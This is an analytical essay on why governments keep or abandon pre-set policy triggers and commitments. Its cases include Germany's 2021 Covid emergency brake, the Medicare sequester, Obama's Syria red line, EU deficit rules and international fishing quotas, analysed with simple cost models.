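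Officials explained in January, after cases had begun to fall, why they had not moved to Level 3. Level 2.5 had closed about 127,000 businesses and other facilities in the Seoul region, while Level 3 would have closed or restricted about 2 million nationwide, as Seo reported in *No Step 3 Increase Without Reversal Rent*. Son Young-rae, a health official, doubted that Level 3 would have helped much, because the virus was spreading mostly through personal contact and the remaining large outbreaks were in places it would not have closed, such as nursing hospitals and detention centres. The government had instead banned private gatherings of five or more people and restricted travel, measures that Son called stronger than those in the Level 3 rules.

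The government's choice could suggest that the rule was too rigid, because Level 3 targeted the wrong places. But cost had influenced earlier decisions too. In November the government declined to tighten restrictions when its criteria supported doing so, and the prime minister warned that excessive controls would cause "other sorts of losses", according to Inquirer's *S. Korea decides against tightening rules amid third wave* (2020).

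The jump from Level 2.5 to Level 3 was so large that officials invented a step between them. The later fall in cases suggests this was a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show how many infections Level 3 would have prevented. A designer could avoid some of this improvising by writing more levels in advance. But as Medicare's cap on yearly cuts demonstrated, smaller steps help only if skipping one doesn't make the next one larger.

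### Costly triggers that held

Congress let one large set of automatic cuts take effect and has kept part of it ever since. The Budget Control Act of 2011 gave a committee of legislators until January 2012 to get a plan enacted to reduce deficits by more than $1.2 trillion. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would save about $109 billion a year from fiscal 2013 to 2021, half of it from defence. It failed, and the cuts began in March 2013.

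Congress later softened the cuts to discretionary spending, the part of the budget it votes on each year. But the cuts to mandatory spending, which continues under permanent laws, took effect every year. CRS's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) lists ten laws that extended them, the latest of which continues Medicare's cut into fiscal 2033. On April 3, 2026, President Trump ordered the cuts for fiscal 2027, according to CRS's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026). OMB expects them to save about $38 billion, including $27 billion from Medicare and a few other health programmes.

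In 2013, Congress blocked a 26.5 percent cut to doctors' Medicare fees under the old formula but let a 2 percent cut to Medicare payments take effect. Both cuts involved the same doctors and legislators, but the smaller one also applied to hospitals, insurers and drug plans.

The 2 percent cut doesn't accumulate either. Medicare pays 98 percent of the normal amount each year, however long the cut lasts. Congress suspended the cut during the pandemic, from May 2020 to March 2022, set it at 1 percent for three months, and then restored it to the same 2 percent. Under the old formula, doctors would have faced a larger cut after every suspension, and Congress would have had more reason to extend the suspension again.

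Legislators also benefit from keeping the Medicare cut, because official estimates count each extension as a saving that Congress can use to offset new spending. The cut is weaker evidence about triggers because it no longer depends on an indicator. The trigger fired once, when the committee failed, and Congress has since chosen to extend the cut.

The size of the cuts doesn't explain everything Congress did. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 extended the automatic cuts, which were taking about $14 billion a year from Medicare, but erased a pay-as-you-go balance that would have required cuts of only about $1.5 billion a year. The larger cut was already in force and extending it counted as a saving, while the smaller one would have been new. Very large cuts have failed under several designs, but the design seems to matter a good deal for small ones.

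Compensation is harder to assess because governments seldom offer it alone. Canada paid income support to fishers and fish-plant workers after it closed the northern cod fishery, and the moratorium held for decades, but so few cod were left that reopening earlier would have earned the boats little. In October 2026, EU ministers kept strict limits on Baltic cod while raising the sprat limit by 44 percent and the central Baltic herring limit by 71 percent, according to *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Larger catches of other fish may have made the cod limits easier to accept, though the boats that gained were not necessarily the ones that had depended on cod.

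## Law and public attention

When the required response is difficult but bearable, whether officials carry it out may depend on what they would lose by refusing. In the compliance condition, that loss is the penalty (P) plus the value of being believed (B). A court can increase it by ordering officials to act, and voters can increase it by punishing leaders who break their word. In 2021 German leaders relied on public pressure to enforce a Covid-19 threshold, and within two months they had written the same threshold into law.

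### Germany's emergency brake as a promise

On March 3, 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed to reopen the country in stages, with an "emergency brake". If a state or region recorded more than 100 new cases a week per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the stricter rules in force until March 7 would return two working days later. The agreement clearly specified the indicator, threshold, response and deadline, but included no way to enforce them. The states had legal power over pandemic measures, and the political agreement did not bind them.

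By March 22 cases were growing exponentially, and the leaders promised again to apply the brake, this time "konsequent" (rigorously), according to the text in the Bundesregierung's *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021). Several states departed from the agreement within days:

- Berlin refused openly. On March 25, its third day above 100, Mayor Michael Müller said that reversing the reopening was not a "viable path", as reported in The Local's *Berlin refuses to go back into hard shutdown despite high infection rate* (2021). He proposed more testing and vaccination instead.
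- North Rhine-Westphalia softened the response. Its premier, Armin Laschet, promised to apply the brake "one-to-one", but he let two households of up to five people meet over Easter. The brake would have allowed each household to meet only one other person, according to The Local's *This is how the major German states are implementing the new lockdown*.
- Saarland stretched an exception. The agreement allowed temporary pilot projects in a few selected regions, with strict testing. Saarland announced that it would reopen outdoor dining, cinemas and gyms across the whole state.

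Other states kept the promise though no law required them to. Hamburg applied the brake and limited contacts to one person from outside the household, and Bavaria also kept to the strict policy.

Müller's argument about the measure was that only one of the three indicators in Berlin's own warning system, the case count, was red. The reproduction number (how many people each infected person goes on to infect) was green, and hospital occupancy was amber. Public sentiment and pressure from business also contributed to the departures, according to DW's *German government's new COVID powers, explained*. *Merkel's last stand* (Rinke and Carrel, 2021) adds that the federal election in September made state leaders keener to reopen, while Merkel was retiring and did not have to face voters.

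Merkel then tried publicity. In a television interview on March 28, she criticized Laschet, the leader of her own party, and insisted there was "no leeway for places over 100", according to DW's *Merkel vows to take tough action on COVID* (2021). She also threatened to change the law. Two days later, Brandenburg tightened its rules, and Laschet said his state was applying the brake by requiring a negative test to enter some shops. In a poll of 5,002 people that week, two-thirds supported Merkel's approach.

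The interview may have moved some leaders, although rising cases also gave them reason to act. Leaders still didn't all respond in the same way. Laschet could still say he had applied the brake everywhere because testing shoppers looked like action, even though the agreement called for a return to the earlier restrictions. On April 9 the federal government announced that it would seek a law. A spokeswoman explained that states were applying the brake "in very different ways", according to The Irish Times' *Merkel overrides regional autonomy to enforce centralised lockdown*.

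### The same threshold as law

The law took effect on April 23. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) describes how it worked, and the table compares the law with the earlier promise.

| | March agreement | April law |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 100 weekly cases per 100,000 for three days | The same |
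| Who had to act | State governments | Nobody, as the restrictions applied automatically |
| Required response | Return to the rules in force until March 7 | Contact limits, closures and a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Enforcement | Political pressure on state leaders | Fines for residents who broke the restrictions |
| Expiry | States were to extend their rules to April 18 | June 30 |

The law took the decision away from state leaders rather than threatening them with a penalty, so a premier who disliked the restrictions could not refuse to impose them. The brake also had a clear end point, because the restrictions ended two days after a district had spent five working days in a row below 100.

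Some state leaders welcomed the change. Restaurant owners blame a premier who chooses to close restaurants, but a premier who is following federal law can say that the federal government made the decision. State bank regulators found prompt corrective action useful for a similar reason. A binding law can therefore reduce the political part of C and also make refusal harder.

Legislators softened the curfew before they made it automatic. They moved its start from 9 p.m. in the draft to 10 p.m. in the final law and let people exercise outdoors alone until midnight. They may have bargained harder than the leaders did in March because they knew they could not quietly relax the rule afterwards.

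Opponents immediately challenged the brake in court. On May 5 the Constitutional Court declined to suspend the curfew while it considered the case, without deciding whether the curfew was constitutional. In November it upheld both the curfew and the contact limits. The judges accepted that a law could impose such restrictions directly, without an official deciding individual cases. Because scientific knowledge was still uncertain, they asked only whether the legislators' assessment of the evidence was tenable, and they found that the choice of 100 cases fell within the legislators' discretion. They also counted in the law's favor that it was short-lived and took effect only in places above the threshold.

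The change from promise to law is good evidence for the weak-binding explanation, because the threshold stayed the same and the variation among states largely disappeared. But by late April hospitals were also under more strain, and the prospect of wider vaccination made it easier to accept restrictions for a few more weeks. The law also never had to hold through a long wave. Infections soon began to fall, so no district spent the full two months under the brake. When weekly cases passed 400 per 100,000 that November, the law had lapsed and no automatic brake was in force. Legislators had a fair reason not to revive it, because many more people had been vaccinated by then.

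### Did the brake slow the virus?

Whether officials carry out a response is a separate question from whether it works. The law seems to have changed behaviour. The federal statistical office, Destatis, reported in *Night-time mobility going down 12 percentage points more with curfew imposed* (2021) that, compared with 2019, people's movement at night fell 12 percentage points more in districts under curfew than in those without one. The figure comes from mobile phone data for the first eight days. Since the curfew districts had more infections, some of their residents may have stayed home out of caution.

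The federal law's effect on infections is harder to establish. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) compared the growth of cases across states in three periods. Cases rose quickly in late March, grew more slowly until April 24, and then fell steeply at a similar rate everywhere. In the middle period, cases grew faster in states with looser limits on private contacts, and this gap disappeared once the law applied. Hamburg had imposed a curfew three weeks earlier, and the law made no significant difference there.

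Schuppert and colleagues considered several other causes. Vaccination had reached mainly older people, but cases also fell sharply among those aged 15 to 59. Spring weather was an unlikely cause because April and May were unusually cold and wet.

Statisticians in Munich were more sceptical. *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16* (Berger, Gauß and colleagues, 2021) found that the reproduction number had been falling since mid-April, before the law. It concluded that the brake might have helped but was not the only cause. Employers had to offer workers regular tests from April 20, and schools had begun mass testing around the same time. Some states had also acted before the law, including Brandenburg, which introduced its own night curfew in high-incidence districts on April 19 (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg, *Coronavirus*, 2021).

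The timing favours the sceptics for at least the first week. Infections usually appear in the case counts several days after they occur, so much of the fall in late April reflects infections from before the law. The curfew itself may also have added little. *Measuring the effects of COVID-19-related night curfews* (2022) compared counties with and without curfews in the state of Hesse during the previous wave, when all had the same other restrictions. The effect of the curfews was limited at best and not significantly different from zero. This doesn't rule out an effect of the whole package, which also included closures and contact limits.

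A stronger test would compare districts just above 100 with those just below. Both groups had similar weather, vaccines and testing rules, but only those above 100 were under the brake. If cases fell equally fast in both groups, the law did little to end the wave, even though it made the trigger hold.

### Laws that leave room to refuse

A court can enforce only what a law requires, and fishing laws can require little. The EU's basic fisheries law, adopted in 2013, set a 2020 deadline for fishing all stocks at a rate consistent with maximum sustainable yield. For 2020, scientists advised no catch of four stocks in western waters, including cod west of Scotland, but ministers allowed some. A campaign group, Friends of the Irish Environment, challenged the catch limits in the Irish High Court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether they were valid.

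The ministers argued that a limit of zero, combined with a ban on throwing bycatch back, would have closed whole fisheries. In June 2023 the court's legal adviser, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, concluded that the 2020 deadline was firm and the limits were invalid. The judges disagreed in January 2024. They held that a later law, a management plan for western waters, gave ministers discretion over bycatch, and that the ministers had not clearly exceeded that discretion.

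Another provision allowed ministers to weigh the deadline against the cost of closing fisheries, so the deadline was less binding than it had looked. The judgment also came more than three years after boats had taken the 2020 catch, so even a victory could have affected only later limits.

British law gives ministers even more freedom. The Fisheries Act 2020 lists eight objectives, including sustainability, scientific evidence and national benefit, and sets no date for ending overfishing. The House of Lords had voted to make sustainability the prime objective, but the House of Commons removed the amendment. When the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, began legal action over the British limits for 2024, it therefore had no single rule like the American ceiling on catches to rely on. A minister who sets limits above the scientific advice can reply that the Act requires ministers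 to balance its objectives.

How strongly a law deters a minister from breaking a trigger therefore depends on both the penalty and the chance that a judge will find a breach. Suppose a minister gains 10 by exceeding the advice but would lose 50 from a court defeat. If the law sets a fixed ceiling and a challenge succeeds nine times in ten, the expected loss is 45 and the minister complies. If the law lists objectives to balance and a challenge succeeds one time in ten, the expected loss is 5 and the minister exceeds the advice, even though the penalty is the same.

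*Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?* (Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues, 2023) examined national limits on deficits, debt or spending that were in force between 1998 and 2019. Here too, having a rule on its own made no apparent difference to whether a country met the EU's limits. Countries whose national rules were well designed, and whose governments obeyed them, complied better with almost all types of EU rule.

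Of the two findings about what helps, the one on design is more useful. National and EU rules often limit nearly the same figure, so a government with a small deficit will usually comply with both, and complying with one does not explain why it complies with the other. The finding on design also agrees with Caselli and Reynaud's result that better-designed rules went with better budget balances. But a rule's design, like its adoption, may partly reflect what the government already intended. Even a constitutional rule such as Germany's debt brake depends on how precisely its text limits a government and on whether someone can challenge a breach in court.

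### Audience costs

Without a court, a trigger may still hold because people are watching. An audience cost is political scientists' term for the penalty a leader faces at home for publicly breaking a commitment. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain how states in a crisis can make their threats believable. A leader who would lose office by backing down has more reason to carry out a threat, and the opponent knows this. In the compliance condition, the audience cost is part of P.

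Audience costs are hard to find in historical records because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid incurring it. If the theory is right, most of the leaders who back down are those who expected to pay little. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around this problem with survey experiments. He gave more than 1,100 American adults a story in which one country invaded another, and randomly varied what the US president did:

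- In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did.
- In another, the president threatened to send troops if the invasion continued. It continued, and the president sent nobody.

In both scenarios, the invasion was the same and the United States did not intervene. When the president had promised to stay out, 33 percent of participants disapproved of how he handled the situation, compared with 49 percent when he had made an empty threat. This 16-point difference is the audience cost. It was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by using some force, and especially clear among politically active people. Participants' explanations suggested that many were worried about their country's reputation.

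Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in some other way, but the 16 points may include more than a penalty for inconsistency, because some people dislike any president who threatens war. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two reactions in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) by adding a version in which the president made the threat and carried it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that disapproval were 33 percent for staying out, 43 percent for threatening and fighting, and 49 percent for threatening and backing down. Then only 6 of the 16 points would be a penalty for inconsistency, and the other 10 would be a penalty for belligerence. Kertzer and Brutger found both reactions, and which one dominated depended on people's attitudes to using force.

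Only the penalty for inconsistency helps a trigger hold. Disapproval of the threat itself discourages leaders from adopting a trigger but gives them no reason to follow through on it.

### How leaders avoid the price

Survey participants are told plainly that the president made a threat and then did nothing, but in practice leaders can dispute both that they made a threat and that they failed to act on it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that leaders usually avoid clear threats to stay free to change course, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

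Leaders can also explain a retreat. In another survey experiment, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that the public punished a president much less for backing down if he said that new information had changed the situation. This is sensible, since voters would not want a president to fight a pointless war for the sake of consistency. But the president often controls the information, so he can use the same excuse when he simply wants to avoid carrying out the threat.

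Merkel's own retreat in March 2021 suggests that a leader may sometimes escape blame by admitting a mistake. On March 22, she and the state leaders had also agreed on a five-day shutdown over Easter. Her allies objected, and on March 24 she cancelled it and asked the public for forgiveness. Rinke and Carrel report that she won praise for her honesty, even from the opposition, and that criticism quickly moved to the state leaders. But she had dropped the plan within two days, before anyone had suffered from relying on it, and people might have been less forgiving of a leader who abandoned a promise after years of public assurances.

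### The red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. He answered that it would be a "red line" if the United States saw "a whole bunch" of them moving around or being used, and that this would change his "calculus". He didn't define how much "a whole bunch" was or commit to a particular response, though many people heard a promise to attack.

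The administration used this vagueness in June 2013. It announced that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and responded by increasing its support for the rebels, including military aid. Obama could say that his calculus had changed, even though he had not ordered air strikes.

That became harder after August 21, when a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count. Videos of the victims spread around the world, and commentators asked whether Obama would keep his word. On August 29 the British House of Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. On August 31 Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to authorize it, although he believed he could act without a vote.

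The American public did not demand that Obama follow through. In a Gallup poll in early September, 36 percent supported a strike and 51 percent opposed it. Obama also began to describe the commitment differently, saying on September 4 that the world had set the red line, not him. Neither chamber of Congress held a full vote, because Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons and Obama asked legislators to wait. In a Pew poll that month, 67 percent approved of his decision to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy.

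Critics regard this as a broken promise that damaged American credibility. Defenders reply that the threat of force produced a better result than a strike would have. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material it had declared. But it had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again in April 2017. President Donald Trump then ordered a missile strike.

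The case supports parts of both theories about audiences. Obama felt enough pressure after the August attack to prepare for a war he had tried to avoid, and his public red line probably added to that pressure. But the voters who could have punished him for inconsistency mostly disliked the response the red line required. Bombing Syria would probably have done him more political harm at home than accepting the Russian proposal.

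### A date and a target

Public attention also helps people who oppose the response. They can organize against a published threshold more easily than a vague policy because they know what will happen and roughly when. In the Syrian case, the request to Congress gave opponents a vote to win and time to lobby. In Germany, the emergency brake passed amid huge protests in Berlin, according to Medical Xpress' *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021), and opponents already had a single federal law to challenge in court.

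Both effects fit into the compliance condition. If attention adds v to the price of an override and w to the political cost of the response, officials comply only if

C + w ≤ P + v + B

In the drought example, the biased council put the cost of cutting the farms' water at $2.6 million. Suppose the penalty and the value of being believed are together worth $2 million, so the council overrides the trigger. If publicity angers residents enough to add $1 million to the cost of an override, the council makes the cuts. But if the farmers respond with a campaign that adds $800,000 to the cost of cutting their water, the cuts cost $3.4 million and an override costs $3 million, so the council overrides the trigger again.

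Attention should help most when the people who benefit from the response are numerous and poorly informed, because the likely losers are usually watching already. Berlin's restaurant owners already knew that the brake would stop them from seating customers, but voters who favoured stricter rules may have learned from a television interview which leaders were not applying them. Attention helps least when the response would burden the audience, as Americans tired of war expected in Syria. The public reaction to Anthropic's 2026 change to its commitments raises the same question of who was watching and what they wanted.

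Researchers could measure the two effects separately by varying publicity while keeping the rule the same. For example, a state could randomly select half of its towns, publicize their reservoir readings, and report the other towns' readings only in technical reports. If publicity mainly makes backing down more politically damaging, the publicized towns should make more of the required cuts. If it mainly helps opponents, those towns should see more lobbying before the threshold is reached and more waivers afterward.

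## When the parties police one another

Judges and voters can hold officials to a promise, but many international agreements have no such outside enforcer. The governments bound by a trigger then have to enforce it on one another. For example, EU finance ministers judge each other's deficits, and fishing nations share catch limits that any of them can exceed.

### Ministers as judges

The EU's excessive deficit procedure applies to countries whose deficit is above 3 percent of GDP. The Council, where the ministers sit, can take it through these steps:

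1. The European Commission reports on the country and considers whether the excess is small and temporary.
2. If it isn't, the Commission asks the Council to find that the deficit is excessive.
3. The Council recommends a correction and sets a deadline.
4. If the country does too little, the Council can find that it has not taken effective action.
5. The Council can give a euro-area country formal notice of what it must do.
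6. If the country still doesn't comply, the Council can fine it.

The accused country has no vote on its own case, but other countries in breach do.

In November 2003 the Commission asked ministers to move Germany and France, which both had deficits of around 4 percent of GDP, to the fifth step, formal notice. This needed two-thirds of the other euro-area countries' weighted votes, or 40 out of 60. In the French case, Germany and Italy held 20 votes between them, so they needed only one ally to block it, and France could vote to protect Germany in the same way. The proposals failed. Ministers put both procedures on hold and accepted promises of future cuts, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain.

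The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision because they were not allowed to suspend the procedure and rewrite their earlier recommendations on their own initiative. But the judges did not require them to punish anyone. If a proposal fails to win enough votes, the procedure stops. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules, and in 2007 the Council closed both cases without a fine.

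Leniency was defensible on economic grounds because both economies were weak and deeper cuts might have weakened them further. But the ministers who agreed with this argument also had their own reasons to accept it.

### What a vote to punish costs

A government deciding whether to punish another has to consider its own future. In a simple model, it votes for a penalty only if

D ≥ S + pL

where D is what it gains from deterring later breaches and S is the cost of a quarrel with the accused. The chance that it will be accused itself is p, and L is what a strict precedent would cost it in that case.

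Suppose D is 5, S is 2 and L is 10. A government with a 20 percent chance of being accused votes to punish, because D is greater than S + 0.2L, which is 4. If a recession raises that chance to 50 percent, the sum rises to 7 and the government votes for leniency. It also votes for leniency if the chance stays at 20 percent but the accused is a powerful neighbour and S is 4, which makes the sum 6. Peer enforcement is therefore weakest when many countries are in trouble or the offender is large. Governments can also leave the punishing to others, because they benefit from deterrence whoever carries it out.

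The 2003 vote fits this model only in part. Spain and Finland had sound budgets and favoured strictness, while Italy's deficit was heading towards the limit. But the Netherlands also favoured strictness, and within a year it was itself subject to the procedure.

### Reversing the vote

After the Greek debt crisis, the EU made fines harder to block. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro-area country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The fine was normally 0.2 percent of GDP and could follow as soon as the Council found that a country had not taken effective action. A separate treaty committed euro-area governments to support the Commission at earlier steps unless a qualified majority opposed it.

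A qualified majority now means 55 percent of the voting states, representing 65 percent of their population. States with just over 35 percent of the population can usually block a penalty under ordinary voting, but they need 65 percent under the reversed rule.

At the end of 2025, five euro-area countries besides France were in the procedure. They had about 30 percent of the population entitled to vote on a French case. With one large ally, such as Spain, they could have blocked an ordinary proposal, but they would have been far short of the majority needed to reject a fine.

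But the reversed vote protects only the penalties the Commission recommends. In July 2016 ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action, which made both liable to a fine. Spain's could have been about €2 billion. The Commission then recommended cancelling both fines, citing the countries' economic difficulties and reforms, and the ministers accepted. The Commission had replaced the ministers as the source of leniency, and it depends on governments' cooperation for much of its other work.

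The decision wasn't obviously wrong. Unemployment in Spain was around 20 percent, and a fine would have added to the deficit it was meant to reduce. Portugal's deficit fell below 3 percent that year, and Spain's did in 2018.

Ministers fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over false statistics on a regional government's accounts. The fines were small, and few ministers expected to face a similar charge, so both S and p were low.

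A reform in 2024 replaced the large fine with smaller ones of up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, partly because the old fine had seemed too severe to use. In Halac and Yared's model, the largest penalty deters best, but the model assumes someone will impose it. Ministers opened procedures against seven countries in July 2024, including France and Italy, and against Austria a year later. In July 2025 they found that Romania, with a deficit above 9 percent of GDP, had not taken effective action, but they could not fine it because it doesn't use the euro. By the end of 2025, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

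### A tuna limit that belonged to nobody

In an EU deficit case, it is at least clear which country is in breach. In 2016 the Indian Ocean's tuna-fishing states adopted a formula that turns an estimate of the skipjack stock into a yearly catch limit, but they did not first agree how to divide that limit. Each state could keep fishing and leave the others to cut back, so together they could exceed the limit without any one state being clearly in breach.

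Indian Ocean skipjack catches exceeded the recommended limit by an average of 26.2 percent a year from 2018 to 2024, according to Merino's *Consideration of Exceptional Circumstances for the skipjack tuna Management Procedure*. That average includes a record catch of 764,521 tonnes in 2024, when the limit was 628,606 tonnes. But IOTC's *Catch Limits for Indian Ocean Tropical Tunas* (2025) puts the 2024 catch at 624,609 tonnes, just below the limit.

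The most likely reason for the gap is that Merino used data from before a correction by Indonesia, one of the largest skipjack producers. IOTC's *Update on the Statistics for Indian Ocean Tropical Tuna Fisheries, 1950-2024* (2025) records that Indonesia submitted new figures for 2024 on October 19, 2025. The lower total is better to use because IOTC's *Review of Indian Ocean Skipjack Tuna Statistical Data* (2026) still gives almost the same number, 623,759 tonnes. Using the lower total reduces the seven-year average excess to about 23 percent. For 2018 to 2023 alone, the excess was about 27 percent, so the correction matters only for the last year.

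Even in 2024, there is little sign that states restrained their fishing. The formula had just raised the limit from 513,572 tonnes, and the Maldives' pole-and-line boats caught 38 percent less than the year before. The 2023 catch of 690,860 tonnes would have exceeded the new limit too.

The breaches have done little visible harm so far. Skipjack are not overfished, and Merino found that catch rates, a rough sign of abundance, had been rising. That may be why nobody felt much urgency about dividing the limit, but it also means the rule has not yet been tested on a shrinking stock.

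### The right to opt out

In 2025 the commission finally set skipjack limits for the seven main fleets, based on their average catches from 2021 to 2023. The limits took effect that October. If all seven fleets caught their full amount and the other fleets repeated their 2024 catch, the total would be about 661,000 tonnes, or 5 percent above the overall limit. *Progress Made at IOTC*, by ISSF, a conservation group with tuna-industry backing, warned that the compromises needed for agreement could lead to catches above the overall limit.

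Any member can exempt itself from a measure by objecting within 120 days, as India, Korea and Somalia did with the skipjack limits. The other members had prepared for objections with a clause that would limit the measure to 2026 and require the commission to review it if objectors accounted for 10 percent or more of the total catch limit. India and Korea together account for about 35,000 tonnes, or under 6 percent, according to IOTC (2026). The clause protects members from restraining themselves while large competitors opt out, but it also gives a large fleet the power to undo the agreement by opting out.

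Repeated objections have left yellowfin tuna with three sets of rules. Most members follow the 2021 version, four follow one from 2019, and India follows one from 2018. As a result, India, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia have no yellowfin limit for 2026.

The secretariat penalizes members that remain bound, without a vote, by subtracting their past excess catches from their next yellowfin limit. This left China with a limit of minus 2,423 tonnes for 2025. Governments don't have to accuse one another, but someone still has to act if a fleet ignores its reduced limit. Eco-Business' *Row over health of Indian Ocean tuna* reports that when a journalist asked about members that exceed their yellowfin limits, the commission gave no examples of action against them.

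Members also supply the catch data from which their limits are calculated. In January 2026 Indonesia used its revised catches to raise its own skipjack limit from 138,000 to 141,387 tonnes. The secretariat circulated the new figure as consistent with the latest data. After the EU objected, IOTC's *On the Interpretation of Resolution 25/03 on Establishing Catch Limits* (2026) concluded that Indonesia's reading might not match the measure's intention and asked for a common method. The change was only 2.5 percent, but if every member revised its past catches upwards, their combined limits would exceed the total.

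The scientists have recommended a lower skipjack limit of 565,745 tonnes a year from 2027 to 2029. To meet it, members would have to cut their catch by about 9 percent from 2024, so it will test the country limits more severely. At their May 2026 meeting, members adopted eight measures, none on skipjack limits, and agreed to keep negotiating over permanent shares, according to IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026). They did divide up a yellowfin limit of 436,867 tonnes for 2027 and 2028, almost 4 percent above the scientists' recommendation (IPNLF's *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session*).

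### North-east Atlantic mackerel

Mackerel moved north in the 2000s as the sea warmed. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 in 2011, and the Faroe Islands' catch also grew rapidly. The newcomers wanted shares that reflected where the fish now were, and the older fishing nations did not want to give up theirs. Since 2010 each government has announced its own quota. Saving Seafood (2025) reported that the governments have repeatedly promised to follow scientific advice on the total catch and then exceeded it after failing to agree on shares.

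Mackerel catches have exceeded ICES's advice by 39 percent on average since 2010, according to its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). For 2026, ICES cut its advised catch by 70 percent, to 174,357 tonnes, because the spawning stock had fallen below the critical level.

| Year | Scientific advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
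| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) |
| 2026 | 174,357 | about 390,000 | about 397,000 (forecast) |

On December 15, 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and took 79.45 percent of it between them, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. The EU and Greenland were not part of the deal. The EU complained that the four had not consulted it and that their total was 72 percent above the advice (EU Reporter).

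The figure the four chose was one of the options in ICES's own table. With that catch, ICES estimated a 57 percent chance that the stock would still be below the critical level in 2027, compared with 50 percent with the advised catch and 39 percent with no fishing at all.

The larger problem was that the quotas added up to too much. The European Commission (2026) calculated that the coastal states' quotas came to about 108 percent of the four-party total. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) estimated that without the deal they would have come to almost 118 percent. Russia, which fishes mostly in international waters, allocated itself another 67,548 tonnes, bringing the sum to about 390,000 tonnes. Every fleet could stay within its government's quota and the combined catch could still be more than twice what scientists advised.

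The actual catch seems to have been close to that sum. *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026) reported that the advice for 2027, about 353,000 tonnes, was 11 percent below the expected 2026 catch, which implies a catch of about 397,000 tonnes. That is still a cut of nearly half from 2025, so governments did respond to the warning, but they cut catches by much less than it called for.

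They were also willing to punish one party, Russia. Every other member of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission agreed to an EU proposal to limit Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. Their vessels may not refuel or take fish from Russian boats that exceed the limit, and the EU, the UK and Iceland also close their ports to those boats (Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026)). The measures took effect on August 28, 2026, despite Russia's objection.

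The model predicts this kind of exception. Relations with Russia were already so bad that a quarrel did little further harm, and limits aimed only at Russia set no precedent for the other parties. Russia took about 9 percent of the 2024 catch, while Norway and the UK together took 53 percent.

Scottish mackerel fishers saw the higher catch advice for 2027 as proof that the four parties had chosen well. Ian Gatt, who chairs an industry group, said the improving stock "vindicates the decision-making process" (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). But the advice rose mainly because scientists found about twice as many young fish as they had assumed, and those fish had hatched before the deal. The extra fish make the four parties' decision less harmful than critics feared, but they don't show that it helped the mackerel recover.

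### Peer enforcement that has worked

If unallocated shares are the main problem, agreed ones should help. The EU, Norway and the UK jointly set a limit for North Sea herring, and for 2026 they chose 328,556 tonnes when scientists had advised 287,772, according to SeafoodSource's *ICES boosts North Sea herring catch advice*. The three still exceeded the advice by 14 percent, but their agreement stopped each from adding its own claim to the total. The mackerel quotas exceeded the scientific advice by more than 120 percent, though that advice had also fallen much further, which made it harder to follow.

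Governments in the organisation that manages Atlantic tuna have not agreed how to share yellowfin, and catches have exceeded the limit for 12 years (Bylett, 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). The same governments do have national quotas for eastern Atlantic bluefin, which recovered after they tightened controls around 2010. Pressure from other governments contributed to that success, but so did the fear that a separate wildlife treaty would ban international trade in bluefin.

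Southern bluefin tuna is a better test because the members punished one of the most powerful among them. In 2006 a review of Japanese markets indicated that Japan had for years caught far more than it reported. The members agreed to cut Japan's quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for 2007 to 2011, and Japan accepted. Each country had a fixed share, so the members knew which one had exceeded it, and only a handful of governments had to agree. The stock has since grown from about a tenth of its unfished size to about a fifth. Enforcement was uneven, since Australia kept its full quota even though Japan questioned its figures too.

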